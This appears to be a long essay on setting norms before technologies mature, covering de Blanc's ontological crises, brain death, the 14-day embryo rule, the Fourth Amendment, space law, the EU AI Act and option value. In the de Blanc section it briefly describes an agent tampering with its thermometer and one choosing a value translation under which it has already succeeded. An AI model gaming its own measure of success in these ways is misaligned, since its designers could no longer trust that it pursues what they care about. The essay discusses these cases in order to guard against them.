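Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) states the problem mathematically for artificial agents that choose actions by predicting and scoring the results. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how one state follows another, and its utility function assigns each state a score. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, its scores may no longer apply to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is a machine that has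 learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

The agent could avoid the crisis by scoring only its own sensations, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's makers care about the room. An agent that scores only its thermometer reading could hold a match to the thermometer.

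His own method is to translate each new state into the old ones. The translation can be uncertain, so a new state might count as 70% one old state and 30% another. The new state's score is then the average of the old states' scores, weighted by those percentages.

To choose the translation, de Blanc also constructs one in the other direction and looks for the pair that lets each model best simulate the other. For example, an agent can predict what will happen after it moves left directly in the new model, or it can translate its present state into the old model, predict there, and translate the result back. A good pair of translations makes the two answers nearly the same for every action, and also makes both models predict nearly the same observations. De Blanc measures the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution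 approximates another. A computer then searches for the translations that minimize the total mismatch, without using the names of the states.

He tested the method on a robot in a corridor. The robot's original model of the corridor has four squares, its sensors detect whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Its new model has five squares. The best translation his program found in ten runs matched the end squares, and the squares next to them, with their old counterparts. It split the new middle square almost evenly, 50.3% to the old second square and 49.6% to the old third. The right-hand end keeps its score of 1 and every other square scores 0, so the robot still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

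The example works because the robot cares only about an end square. If it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would give the new middle square a score of 0.496. That score reflects how the square maps between the two models, and the robot's earlier goal doesn't explain why standing there should now be worth about half as much as success.

The ventilator case gives a similar result. Suppose the old model has two states, alive and dead, with scores of 1 and 0, and the new model has three. Patients with a working brain and a beating heart clearly translate to "alive", and patients with neither clearly translate to "dead". In the third state, the patient's heart beats but the brain has permanently stopped. Let *w* be the weight that the translation gives to "alive" for this state.

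| New state | Weight on "alive" | Weight on "dead" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and heart working | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heart only | *w* | 1 − *w* | *w* |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The patient in the middle is worth *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0 = *w*, and the old scores are compatible with any value of *w* from 0 to 1. Two doctors in 1900 could both have scored life at 1 and death at 0, one because she valued consciousness and the other because he thought the living body sacred. They would have agreed about every patient they ever treated, yet she would set *w* at 0 and he would set it at 1.

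De Blanc's method would choose *w* by how the states follow one another. In a simplified version of his requirement, translating into the old model and then predicting must give the same result as predicting with the new model and then translating. Suppose that in the old model a seriously ill patient who is alive today has a 90% chance of being alive tomorrow, and that dead patients stay dead. In the new model, the heart of a patient in the middle state has a 60% chance of still beating tomorrow. If *w* is 0.5, translating first gives a 45% chance of "alive" tomorrow (0.5 × 0.9), while predicting first gives 30% (0.6 × 0.5). The two answers differ by *w* × (0.9 − 0.6), so they agree only if *w* is 0, which means the patient counts as dead.

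Now suppose engineers build a better ventilator, which raises the chance of the patient's heart still beating tomorrow to 90%. The mismatch disappears whatever *w* is, and this requirement no longer rules out counting him as fully alive. But his brain is in the same condition as before, and it would be strange if a better ventilator could change what we owe him in this way.

The full method also compares observations, but the result then depends on what the old model recorded. The patient in the middle looks alive if it recorded a pulse, but dead if it recorded whether patients answered to their names. Whoever decided what the model should record would have largely decided the moral question, perhaps without noticing.

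### Whether continuity is a moral reason

What a state leads to does sometimes matter morally. The Harvard committee required the coma to be irreversible, so its criterion depended on what could happen next. Doctors treat a deeply unconscious patient who will wake up next week as a living person, because he has a life to return to. When people value a state for what it leads to, a translation keeps much of that value if it preserves which states lead to which.

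But then the sequence is worth preserving because the waking life at the end of it is valuable. Someone who thinks the living body is sacred in itself would not accept poor prospects as a reason to count a patient as dead. De Blanc's method chooses the translation before using the scores, so it applies the same translation to both people. It doesn't use their reasons for valuing life, which they would need to consult.

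The method is still useful as a safeguard. An agent that could pick any translation might choose one under which it had already succeeded, as a supplier might choose the meaning of "company" that its robots already satisfy. A rule that fixes the translation regardless of what anyone wants prevents this. A council could start from the most structurally similar translation and require anyone who prefers another to argue for it.

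De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it takes too much computation for large models, and suggests that people who want to build agents that serve human values should find out how humans reinterpret their own. The Harvard report records people doing this. Committee members looked at the new cases, asked what the old distinction was for, and drew a line they could defend in public.

### Revising concepts on purpose

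Philosophers of technology now study episodes of this kind as conceptual disruption. Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026), in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*, credit Guido Löhr with defining a disruption as an interruption in how adequately concepts function. *What is conceptual disruption* distinguishes gaps, where people lack a concept they need, from conflicts between concepts. It also separates disruption of a single concept from disruption of a cluster or a whole conceptual scheme. The patient on the ventilator exposed a gap, because doctors had no settled category for him. A companion robot creates a conflict, because it fits fairly well under both "appliance" and "companion", which people treat very differently. Hopster, Löhr and colleagues point out in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* that contact between cultures can also disrupt concepts.

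One response is conceptual engineering, which *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, by Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, defines as introducing, eliminating or revising words and concepts. People who revise a concept under pressure from a new technology often just want to keep it working, although the word "engineering" suggests improvement. The concept of "brain death" would have been no use to a doctor in 1900, who never saw a patient with a dead brain and a beating heart. It improved on the confused years after ventilators arrived, but it didn't correct a mistake that doctors had been making for centuries.

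Revising a concept to keep it useful for one purpose can make it less useful for another. The surgeon waiting for a kidney, the hospital short of beds and the patient's wife all need to know whether he is dead, but for different reasons. The committee openly mentioned organs, so a critic could suspect that it had fitted the definition to the demand for them. As a partial safeguard, it recommended that doctors who declare a patient dead take no part in a later transplant from that patient. But transplant surgeons could still help write the definition, and one member of the committee, Joseph Murray, was a pioneer of kidney transplantation. The town could go further than Harvard did and keep robot suppliers off any panel that decides what counts as company.

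Recent work asks whether people can prepare concepts before a technology disrupts them. *Conceptualising conceptual resilience* reports that most of the literature uses conceptual engineering to diagnose and repair disruptions, whereas Lundgren suggested in 2024 that philosophers should try to prevent them. People in a town that expects companion robots can prepare to some extent by asking now which parts of companionship they care about. Preparing for technologies nobody has imagined is harder. A philosopher in 1850 had no particular reason to ask whether being alive depended on a heartbeat or a working brain, although a good story could have given her one.

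The history of brain death is fairly encouraging for people who put aims first. Ventilators changed how doctors understood death, but almost nobody concluded that killing patients was now acceptable. The value survived because people's reasons for holding it didn't depend on ventilators. Still, people who put aims first can't claim that the original words settled the new cases, or that a shared reference guarantees an answer. This is another argument for recording the reasons behind a target. If the two doctors of 1900 had recorded why they thought life was worth protecting, they could have spared their successors some confusion, though the record would also have shown that they disagreed.

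Those who want to map the future first can fairly say that the committee needed facts about comas that nobody could have collected before ventilators existed, and that people sometimes need a new category before they can ask the right moral question. It doesn't follow that the new category answers that question. A full description of the patient on the ventilator, including every reflex and the odds for every organ, would still leave *w* open.

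## How norms fixed in advance have fared

Many people have faced the council's task of writing a norm for something before anyone has lived with it. Four well-documented cases are a limit on embryo research, the American ban on unreasonable searches, a treaty about outer space and the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The norms range from a single number to a general value, and different people have had the power to reinterpret each one.

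### Fourteen days

Four years after the first baby conceived outside the body was born, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for such techniques. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock report, proposed making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, scientists at that time still found it hard to keep embryos alive, and 14 days seemed more than enough.

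Warnock's committee admitted that embryos develop continuously and that a day couldn't be chosen on biology alone. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. Some people who cared only about pain would have allowed about 22 days, minus a few for safety. The committee settled on 14 days, just before the appearance of the primitive streak, a ridge of cells that forms around the fifteenth day and marks the last stage at which identical twins can form. It also wanted a precise limit to calm the public. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

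For decades the 14-day rule barely constrained scientists, because their embryos died well before the limit. The record in 2003 was nine days, according to *Using human embryos in research*. In 2016 a British and an American team grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that both were respecting an international norm, though only the British team was also bound by law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), found no study that had gone past day 14, even in countries that might allow it.

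The American team's decision is fairly good evidence that a limit fixed early can restrain people once it starts to matter. The evidence is weaker because nobody knew how to keep a human embryo developing normally for much longer anyway. Researchers have since grown monkey embryos for about 27 days, but nobody knows whether the same methods would work for human embryos.

People asked to move the 14-day limit once it began to matter. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took longer culture off its list of prohibited research, although it wanted public support and a special review before anyone tried it. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended a limit of 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*), but only Parliament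 can make that change. In an article for the HFEA, its chief executive acknowledged that some people who accept embryo research would like scientists to learn more from the current 14 days first. In late 2026 the limit was still 14 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* presented several possible futures for it.

The Warnock committee recorded its reasons, as the council should, but the record doesn't settle whether to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research to 28 days. If the limit was meant to prevent pain, it could probably be extended, because *The beginning of becoming a human* reports that an embryo cannot feel anything until long after day 14. If it was meant to protect an individual who can no longer become twins, nothing relevant has changed since 1984. The committee chose a number that people with different reasons could accept, which made agreement easier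 at the time but left its successors to argue about which reason should count.

The word "embryo" has caused as much trouble as the number. The committee took the meeting of egg and sperm as its starting point. It also discussed cloning by putting an adult's nucleus into a fertilised egg, and Parliament banned a procedure of that kind in 1990. But the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 used an unfertilised egg. In 2001 a judge ruled that a human embryo made in this way would fall outside the Act, which referred to embryos "where fertilisation is complete". Parliament then passed an emergency ban on implanting one. Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Act had covered such embryos. The judges reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body, however they were made.

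The 14-day limit on embryo research may be harder to apply to embryo models, which scientists build from stem cells. Some closely resemble parts of an embryo 18 to 21 days old. A model has no fertilisation to count from and may skip some stages of development, so it isn't clear when its fourteenth day would be. The Nuffield Council reports that Britain has no specific legal framework for research on these models, though scientists and a charity have proposed a voluntary code.

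### Unreasonable searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution dates from 1791. It protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). In 1791 an official generally had to enter a home to find out what someone kept there.

The telephone made it possible to listen to private conversations without entering a home. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents who tapped a bootlegger's phone lines from outside his home had not conducted a search because they had not trespassed. Justice Louis Brandeis, who had defended the right to be let alone in 1890, dissented. He warned that the government might one day find ways to reproduce private papers in court without taking them out of the drawer.

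The Court accepted his view in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public phone booth and listened to Charles Katz place bets. The Court held that this was a search, because the amendment protects people rather than places. Later courts adopted the test Justice Harlan proposed, under which the amendment protects a person who expected privacy if society is prepared to regard that expectation as reasonable.

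*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) concerned agents who pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house in Oregon to detect lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search, partly because the public did not generally use such devices. Today anyone can buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone. If the protection depends on a device being rare, it may weaken as the device spreads, even if people object to being watched at home as much as ever.

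The test from *Katz* has a similar weakness, because a government that watches everyone can teach them to expect no privacy. In 1979 the justices imagined the government announcing on national television that officers would enter homes without warrants. Viewers might then stop expecting privacy at home, and the justices said courts would have to ask what people were entitled to expect rather than what they did expect. Similarly, if residents stopped asking for company, the council would need to ask what company they were entitled to.

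In the same 1979 case, the Court ruled that callers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dialled, because they gave those numbers to the phone company. This reasoning would have left little privacy to people with mobile phones, which constantly send their location to companies, so the Court limited it. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that, since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company.

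On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court voted six to three to extend this protection to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a geofence warrant to make Google look for phones that had been near the scene. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that police had sought only two hours of data. Justice Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid.

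Judges have applied the Fourth Amendment, a single sentence ratified in 1791, to microphones, thermal imaging and phone records without any change to its text, but they have been slow. The ruling that allowed wiretaps without a warrant stood for 39 years. The geofence ruling came seven years after the robbery in that case, and by then Google had announced that it would start keeping location histories on users' own phones.

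### Ice on the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate the Moon or any other part of outer space by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use, and occupation. When diplomats agreed on this, a few uncrewed probes had landed on the Moon, but nobody had brought anything back. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to fear that the other would get there first and claim it.

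The Outer Space Treaty's ban on national claims to territory has held. American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969 without claiming any land, and no government has claimed territory there since. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit above them where communications satellites stay in place, but other governments rejected the claim. The absence of lunar claims is weaker evidence than it seems, because no country has yet been able to settle the Moon or defend land there.

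The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating the Moon, but it leaves unclear whether mining counts as appropriation. Suppose a company digs ten tonnes of ice out of a lunar crater and sells it to make rocket fuel. Supporters of mining compare this to fishing, since nobody owns the high seas but a crew owns its catch. Critics can reply that lunar ice, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself, and that a mine might occupy the best crater for thirty years. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens ownership of whatever they extract in space, while denying that it was claiming sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

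The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to setting international rules for mining them once mining became feasible. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The agreement's content may explain this, since it placed more obligations on its members than the 1967 Outer Space Treaty had. Its low membership therefore doesn't establish that governments agree more readily before they can tell who will profit.

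A United Nations working group is now drafting principles for the use of space resources. Space Renaissance International (2025), an observer at the talks, quotes a proposed sentence under which extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Members had not yet agreed on it. The United States and its partners had already put almost the same sentence into the Artemis Accords, their 2020 principles for exploring the Moon. The word "inherently" means that some kinds of mining could still break the Outer Space Treaty, but the sentence doesn't specify which.

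Almost sixty years after the Outer Space Treaty, governments still appeal to its ban on appropriation but disagree about what it forbids. The working group's draft preamble, published by COPUOS (the UN's space committee), calls the treaty the "cornerstone" of space law. Bracketed text, still under negotiation, adds that the new principles create no binding obligations. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* reports that the working group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September 2026 and meet again on 24 September.

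### A definition of artificial intelligence

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. A program for ranking job applicants would be high-risk, for example, and a spam filter would not. The Commission defined AI as software that was built with certain listed techniques and produced results "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

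The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems largely according to their intended purpose. General-purpose models already existed, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 almost a year earlier, but they became prominent only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A system that can write a poem, rank job applicants and describe a rash has no single intended purpose, so sorting by purpose doesn't work well for it. Legislators added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. They also revised the Act's definition of AI, removing the list of techniques and changing "human-defined objectives" to "explicit or implicit objectives".

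The first definition needed major changes within about two years, which the EU could make fairly easily because the law had not yet passed. If legislators had adopted the proposal at once, companies might have spent a lot of money complying with categories that were already out of date. The final Act also sets a new threshold that may soon be outdated. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose a systemic risk. The drafters planned for change by letting the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law.

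The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and legislators amended it within two years. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment would have applied six days later, but they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is August 2028. The Commission also interprets the Act, and Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes its new draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

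The postponement is weak evidence that the EU's concepts failed again, since legislators justified it as a way to make the Act simpler to apply. The same amendments add two bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission did not list either in 2021, but almost anyone then would have agreed that both were wrong. Legislators needed to learn more about what AI could do, and then applied a value they already had.

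### Who can change a norm

| Norm | Level of target | Disputed word | Who can reinterpret or change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day rule | Numerical limit | "Embryo" | Parliament can change the number, and courts interpret the word | Unchanged but under review |
| Ban on unreasonable searches | Value | "Search" | Mainly the Supreme Court | Same text, wider protection |
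| Outer Space Treaty | Principle with an applied rule | "Appropriation" | Governments, largely by what they do | Same text, dispute over mining |
| AI Act | Definition within applied rules | "AI system" | EU legislators, with guidelines from the Commission | Amended and partly postponed |

In all four cases, people have argued about what a noun covers. Making one part of a norm more precise therefore helps only with that part. The number 14 is clear, but people also need to know what to count from. The town's staffing ratio has the same problem, because it gives a clear number, five, without making clear who counts as a carer.

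One advantage of precise numbers is that the people they restrain can't easily reinterpret them. A laboratory can't convince itself that the twentieth day is the thirteenth, but a government that wants lunar ice can much more easily convince itself that mining isn't appropriation, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over a complaint against it. The government is in a similar position to a robot supplier who gets to define "company". US police have less freedom to reinterpret their limits, because judges have the last word on what counts as a search.

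An independent interpreter also lets people correct a norm without starting again. The House of Lords could bring cloned embryos under the 1990 Act in one ruling, whereas Britain's regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024 and still had to wait for Parliament. But correction by judges makes the law less predictable and gives a few unelected people a great deal of power. The council could get some predictability and some flexibility by writing a number into its charter and asking a panel of residents and carers to decide what the words around it cover.

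Four cases can't show how often early norms succeed, especially when all four are famous partly because they lasted or because people still argue about them. Nobody has counted the norms that people forgot. In 1899, for example, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. Some renewed the ban in 1907, but several major powers did not join, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities from the air. Including that declaration would make abstract wording, and fixing norms before a technology matures, look less successful.

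### Whether the abstract norms were right

The two most abstract norms have kept their original text, but this may be because it required so little. A treaty against "bad conduct in space" would have lasted sixty years too, but it would have been useless. The Fourth Amendment's wording has also lasted because the Constitution is very hard to amend, so Americans could have kept it without agreeing with it.

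One test of a norm is whether it stopped people from doing something they wanted to do. The Fourth Amendment passes, since the Court overturned Katz's conviction because of it. So does the 14-day rule, at least for the American scientists who stopped their embryo experiments in 2016 although no law required them to. The evidence for the Outer Space Treaty is weaker. It may have discouraged the superpowers from claiming the Moon, but they might not have tried anyway once they saw how much it cost to go there.

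Even so, the words of the Fourth Amendment don't fully explain why it came to protect phone calls. The justices of 1928 and 1967 had the same text and reached opposite conclusions about listening in on calls. The later Court seems to have followed the reason behind the text, that officials should not be able to examine people's private lives whenever they like. Brandeis had applied that reason to wiretapping in 1928, which suggests that it meant something definite before the Court accepted his answer. A sceptic could reply that we remember Brandeis because his side won, and that his colleagues also thought they were being faithful to the amendment.

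The abstract norms were probably right about their central cases. Few people now think police should enter homes without a good reason, or that a country should own the Moon because it landed there first. The norms gave little guidance on other cases, which judges and governments decided. This supports fixing the central cases early, but it gives much less support to the idea that people can use a well-chosen general principle to decide what to do with an invention nobody foresaw.

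The people who supplied the rest could also rely on many concepts that had not changed. When the Court considered phone records, nobody doubted what a person was, or that people have private lives. None of the four cases involved a change as deep as the one Rees predicts, in which many basic concepts become unclear at once. The embryo models probably come closest. Lawmakers who want to apply the old limit to them have to decide what an embryo is and which of Warnock's reasons they accept, and each answer may depend on the other.

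## When it pays to wait before committing

Warnock's committee could have asked the government to wait until scientists knew more about embryos. A later committee would have had better facts, but by then some laboratories might have been growing embryos for weeks and lobbying to continue. Economists have worked out how to weigh the gain from such a delay against the danger, mostly in work on forests and rivers.

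### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs is often a reason to restrict it. Claude Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Someone who fells a forest loses both the trees and the chance to act on anything she later learns about their worth.

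Suppose a woman owns a small wood. Houses on the land would be worth 50 to her in later years. The wood would be worth 80 if it contains a useful medicinal plant and nothing if it doesn't, and the odds are even. If she decides on today's averages, she compares 50 with 40 and builds. If she waits until botanists have looked, she will keep the wood half the time and build the other half, which gives her 65 on average. The extra 15 is the value of leaving the wood standing until she knows, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

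Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *D* is the later value of developing the land and *P* the later value of preserving it, then

option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the owner gets if she learns first and then chooses. The second is what she gets if she picks the use with the better average now. Option value is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

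Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. People seem to grasp some of this intuitively. In Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), subjects who expected more information before their later choices tended to take less irreversible positions at the start.

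Waiting is not always right. If the woman could earn an extra 20 by building this year, she would get 70 in total and should build. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected a critic who had confused option value, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of preservation, which can be negative. They also quoted Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

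Waiting also has option value only if people learn something from it. The OECD lists three conditions for this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather more information. If the council puts off its decision about robots for ten years and nobody studies the matter, it will face the same choice with the same odds.

### Two targets for the town

In an invented example, the council is choosing between two targets for 2060. Under target A, frail people live in their own homes with machines to help them. Under target B, they live together and human carers look after them. The council puts the probability that A is the right target at 0.6, and B at 0.4. Achieving the right target is worth 100 to the town, and achieving the wrong one 20.

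If the council locks in A now, its expected result is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If it waits until it knows which target is right, it gets 100, unless others settle the matter first. The carers might leave for another town, or the regional hospital might sign a contract that covers everyone. Suppose this happens with probability *h* and leaves the town with a result worth only 10. Waiting then has an expected result of 100 × (1 − *h*) + 10 × *h*, or 100 − 90*h*, which is better than 68 as long as *h* is below about 0.36.

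What the council learns is unlikely to be certain. If it is right only 80% of the time, waiting yields 84 when nobody interferes, and waiting is better than committing now only if *h* is below about 0.22.

The council could also adopt A provisionally and revise it later at a loss of *k*. If the council eventually learns for certain which target is right, and nobody else settles the matter first, it gets 100 when A is right and 100 − *k* when B is right, for an average of 100 − 0.4*k*.

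| What the council does | Expected result | Better than locking in A if |
|---|---|---|
| Locks in A now | 68 | – |
| Waits for certain knowledge | 100 − 90*h* | *h* is below about 0.36 |
| Waits for knowledge that is right 80% of the time | 84 − 74*h* | *h* is below about 0.22 |
| Adopts A now and revises it on certain knowledge | 100 − 0.4*k* | *k* is below 80 |

If revising the target would lose 10 in value, adopting it provisionally yields 96, which is 28 more than locking it in on the same day. So whether people can reverse a target may matter more than when they adopt it. Waiting yields 82 if *h*, the chance that others will settle the matter, is 0.2. In this example, provisional adoption beats waiting whenever *k*, the value lost by revising, is less than 225 times *h*. When *h* is 0.1, the council should adopt A provisionally if *k* is less than 22.5.

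These results depend on *k* staying low, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests that it will rise as the town comes to rely on the machines. Once revision costs more than 80, the council does better to keep a wrong target than to replace it, so its provisional target is locked in. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* notes that governments rarely repeal regulations, so planners can't assume that revision costs will be low.

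Living with A may also make the council's later evidence less reliable, since residents who have grown attached to their machines are poorer judges of whether they need them. If that evidence is right only 80% of the time, it will point to B in 44% of cases, and provisional adoption will yield 84 − 0.44*k*. Provisional adoption then beats lock-in only if *k* is below about 36, less than half the earlier limit.

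A sceptical councillor might refuse to assign probabilities like 0.6 and 0.4. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* studies people who have no probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It reports results similar to the usual ones, but with important quantitative differences. The worst result of locking in A is 20 and the worst result of provisional adoption is 100 − *k*, so the limit on *k* is still 80. But the worst result of waiting is 10, however unlikely it is that anyone will interfere. A council that followed this cautious rule would therefore rather lock in a target today than wait.

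### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The example doesn't specify how the council finds out which target is right. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which people can do without going ahead, from dependent learning, which requires them to go ahead at least in part. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants while the forest stands, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing something now.

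Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common in decisions about conservation, but it may be less common in decisions about values. As L. A. Paul's examples suggest, people may have to live with a robot to know what it is like, so a town that keeps robots out will learn little about it. The town could learn by watching another, but only if that other town has already let robots in.

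How large a trial needs to be depends on how much more people would learn by enlarging it. If the council would learn nearly as much from putting robots in one house as in forty, it should try one. But some effects appear only on a larger scale. Residents of one house can still visit neighbours who have no robots, so the council can't learn from that house what happens when most people have stopped visiting. It would see that only once most people had robots, and by then it would be hard to go back.

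### Possibilities nobody has listed

The council's model contains two targets, one of which is right. People who want to map the future first will object that the model assumes the possibilities can be listed in advance, which they deny. In the usual Bayesian account of learning, a person starts with a complete list of possibilities and crosses some off as evidence comes in, but never adds any.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory in which the list of possibilities can grow. Their example is French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but never considered that the bowls might help spread the fever. In other cases people discover a new outcome, as Europeans did with syphilis after Columbus's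 voyages, or a new action, such as recording sound.

In Karni and Vierø's theory, a possibility assigns one outcome to every available action. With two actions and two outcomes there are 2² = 4 possibilities, and discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9. Karni and Vierø argue that whoever discovers it should then take probability from the old possibilities in proportion to what each had, so that their relative odds stay the same.

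In the town, a councillor might think of target C, a street where old and young households share machines and look after one another. If the council gives C a probability of 0.25, A falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and B from 0.4 to 0.3, which keeps the odds between them at three to two. The rule doesn't determine what probability C should get.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who have written on growing awareness, argue that discovering a new possibility can change the old odds, because the discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. If the council realises that swindlers could speak to residents through their machines, it has both a new danger to consider and a reason to think worse of A compared with B. This seems right, and it means that a formula alone is not enough to revise a list of possible futures.

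The discussion so far has assumed that the council knows what it has discovered. More often, it only suspects that its list of possible outcomes is incomplete. A later theory, in Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), adds an outcome that means "none of the above". This lets a patient choosing between two drugs allow for a side effect that nobody has described yet. The theory also gives the unknown outcome a value, which is low for people who fear it and high for people who find it exciting.

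This suspicion can strengthen or weaken the case for waiting, depending on what the council expects to learn. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that neither A nor B is right, and that each is worth 20 in that case. Locking in A is now worth 56. If the council would discover the right target by waiting, and nobody interfered, it would get 100, a gain of 44. If it would learn only that A and B were both wrong, it would still have to choose one of them in those cases. Waiting would then be worth 80, a gain of 24, which is less than the 32 it stood to gain when the list was complete.

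People who want to map first need to show both that there are possibilities we haven't thought of and that we are likely to think of them if we wait. That is sometimes a reasonable hope, but Karni and Vierø point out that discoveries can increase people's sense of ignorance as well as reduce it. Exploring the Earth left fewer regions unknown, whereas discovering DNA's structure answered some questions in biology and raised many more. If learning about machine companionship is like studying DNA, the council could wait twenty years and end up further from an answer than it thought it was at the start.

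Steele and Stefánsson add that people can learn to recognise when they are likely to be surprised, even though they can't say by what. The council has good reason to expect more surprises from a talking machine than from a new roof, so it can keep more money in reserve for the machine.

### A preference for flexibility

In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed how to study the wish to keep options open without first listing what might happen. He considered people who choose a menu today and an item from it later. For example, a resident might choose a human carer over a robot if she had to decide now. If she still prefers a menu with both to a menu with only the carer, she seems to doubt that she will always want what she wants now, because the robot option would add no value for her if she were sure her tastes would never change.

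Kreps proved that if a person never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, and her choices meet one further consistency condition, she chooses as though she had several possible future tastes in mind and expected to pick the best item for whichever one she turned out to have. For example, the resident might value the carer at 10 and the robot at 4 on sociable days, and the carer at 5 and the robot at 8 on days when she wants to be left in peace. Summed over the two kinds of day, the carer alone scores 15, the robot alone scores 12, and a menu with both scores 10 + 8 = 18. Kreps's method derives tastes like these from her choices among menus, so she never has to describe them herself.

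Keeping an option open can be valuable because people don't know what they will want, as well as because they don't know what the world will be like. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies a similar idea to conservation and finds that uncertainty about future preferences can give people strong reasons to preserve things like biodiversity.

But the resident can rank only menus whose items she can name, so she can't say how much she would pay for an option nobody has invented. Kreps's first condition also excludes people who reasonably want fewer options. A man trying to stop smoking may prefer a kitchen without cigarettes because he expects to be tempted, not because his tastes are fixed. A council could, for the same reason, ban robots that plead with residents. Flexibility is worth having when people expect to be better informed later, but much less so when they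 expect someone to manipulate their choices.

### How long the choice stays open

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that people's choices this century could shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts. If he is right, both *h* and *k* may soon be much higher. Someone else may settle the matter first, and it may then be impossible to change.

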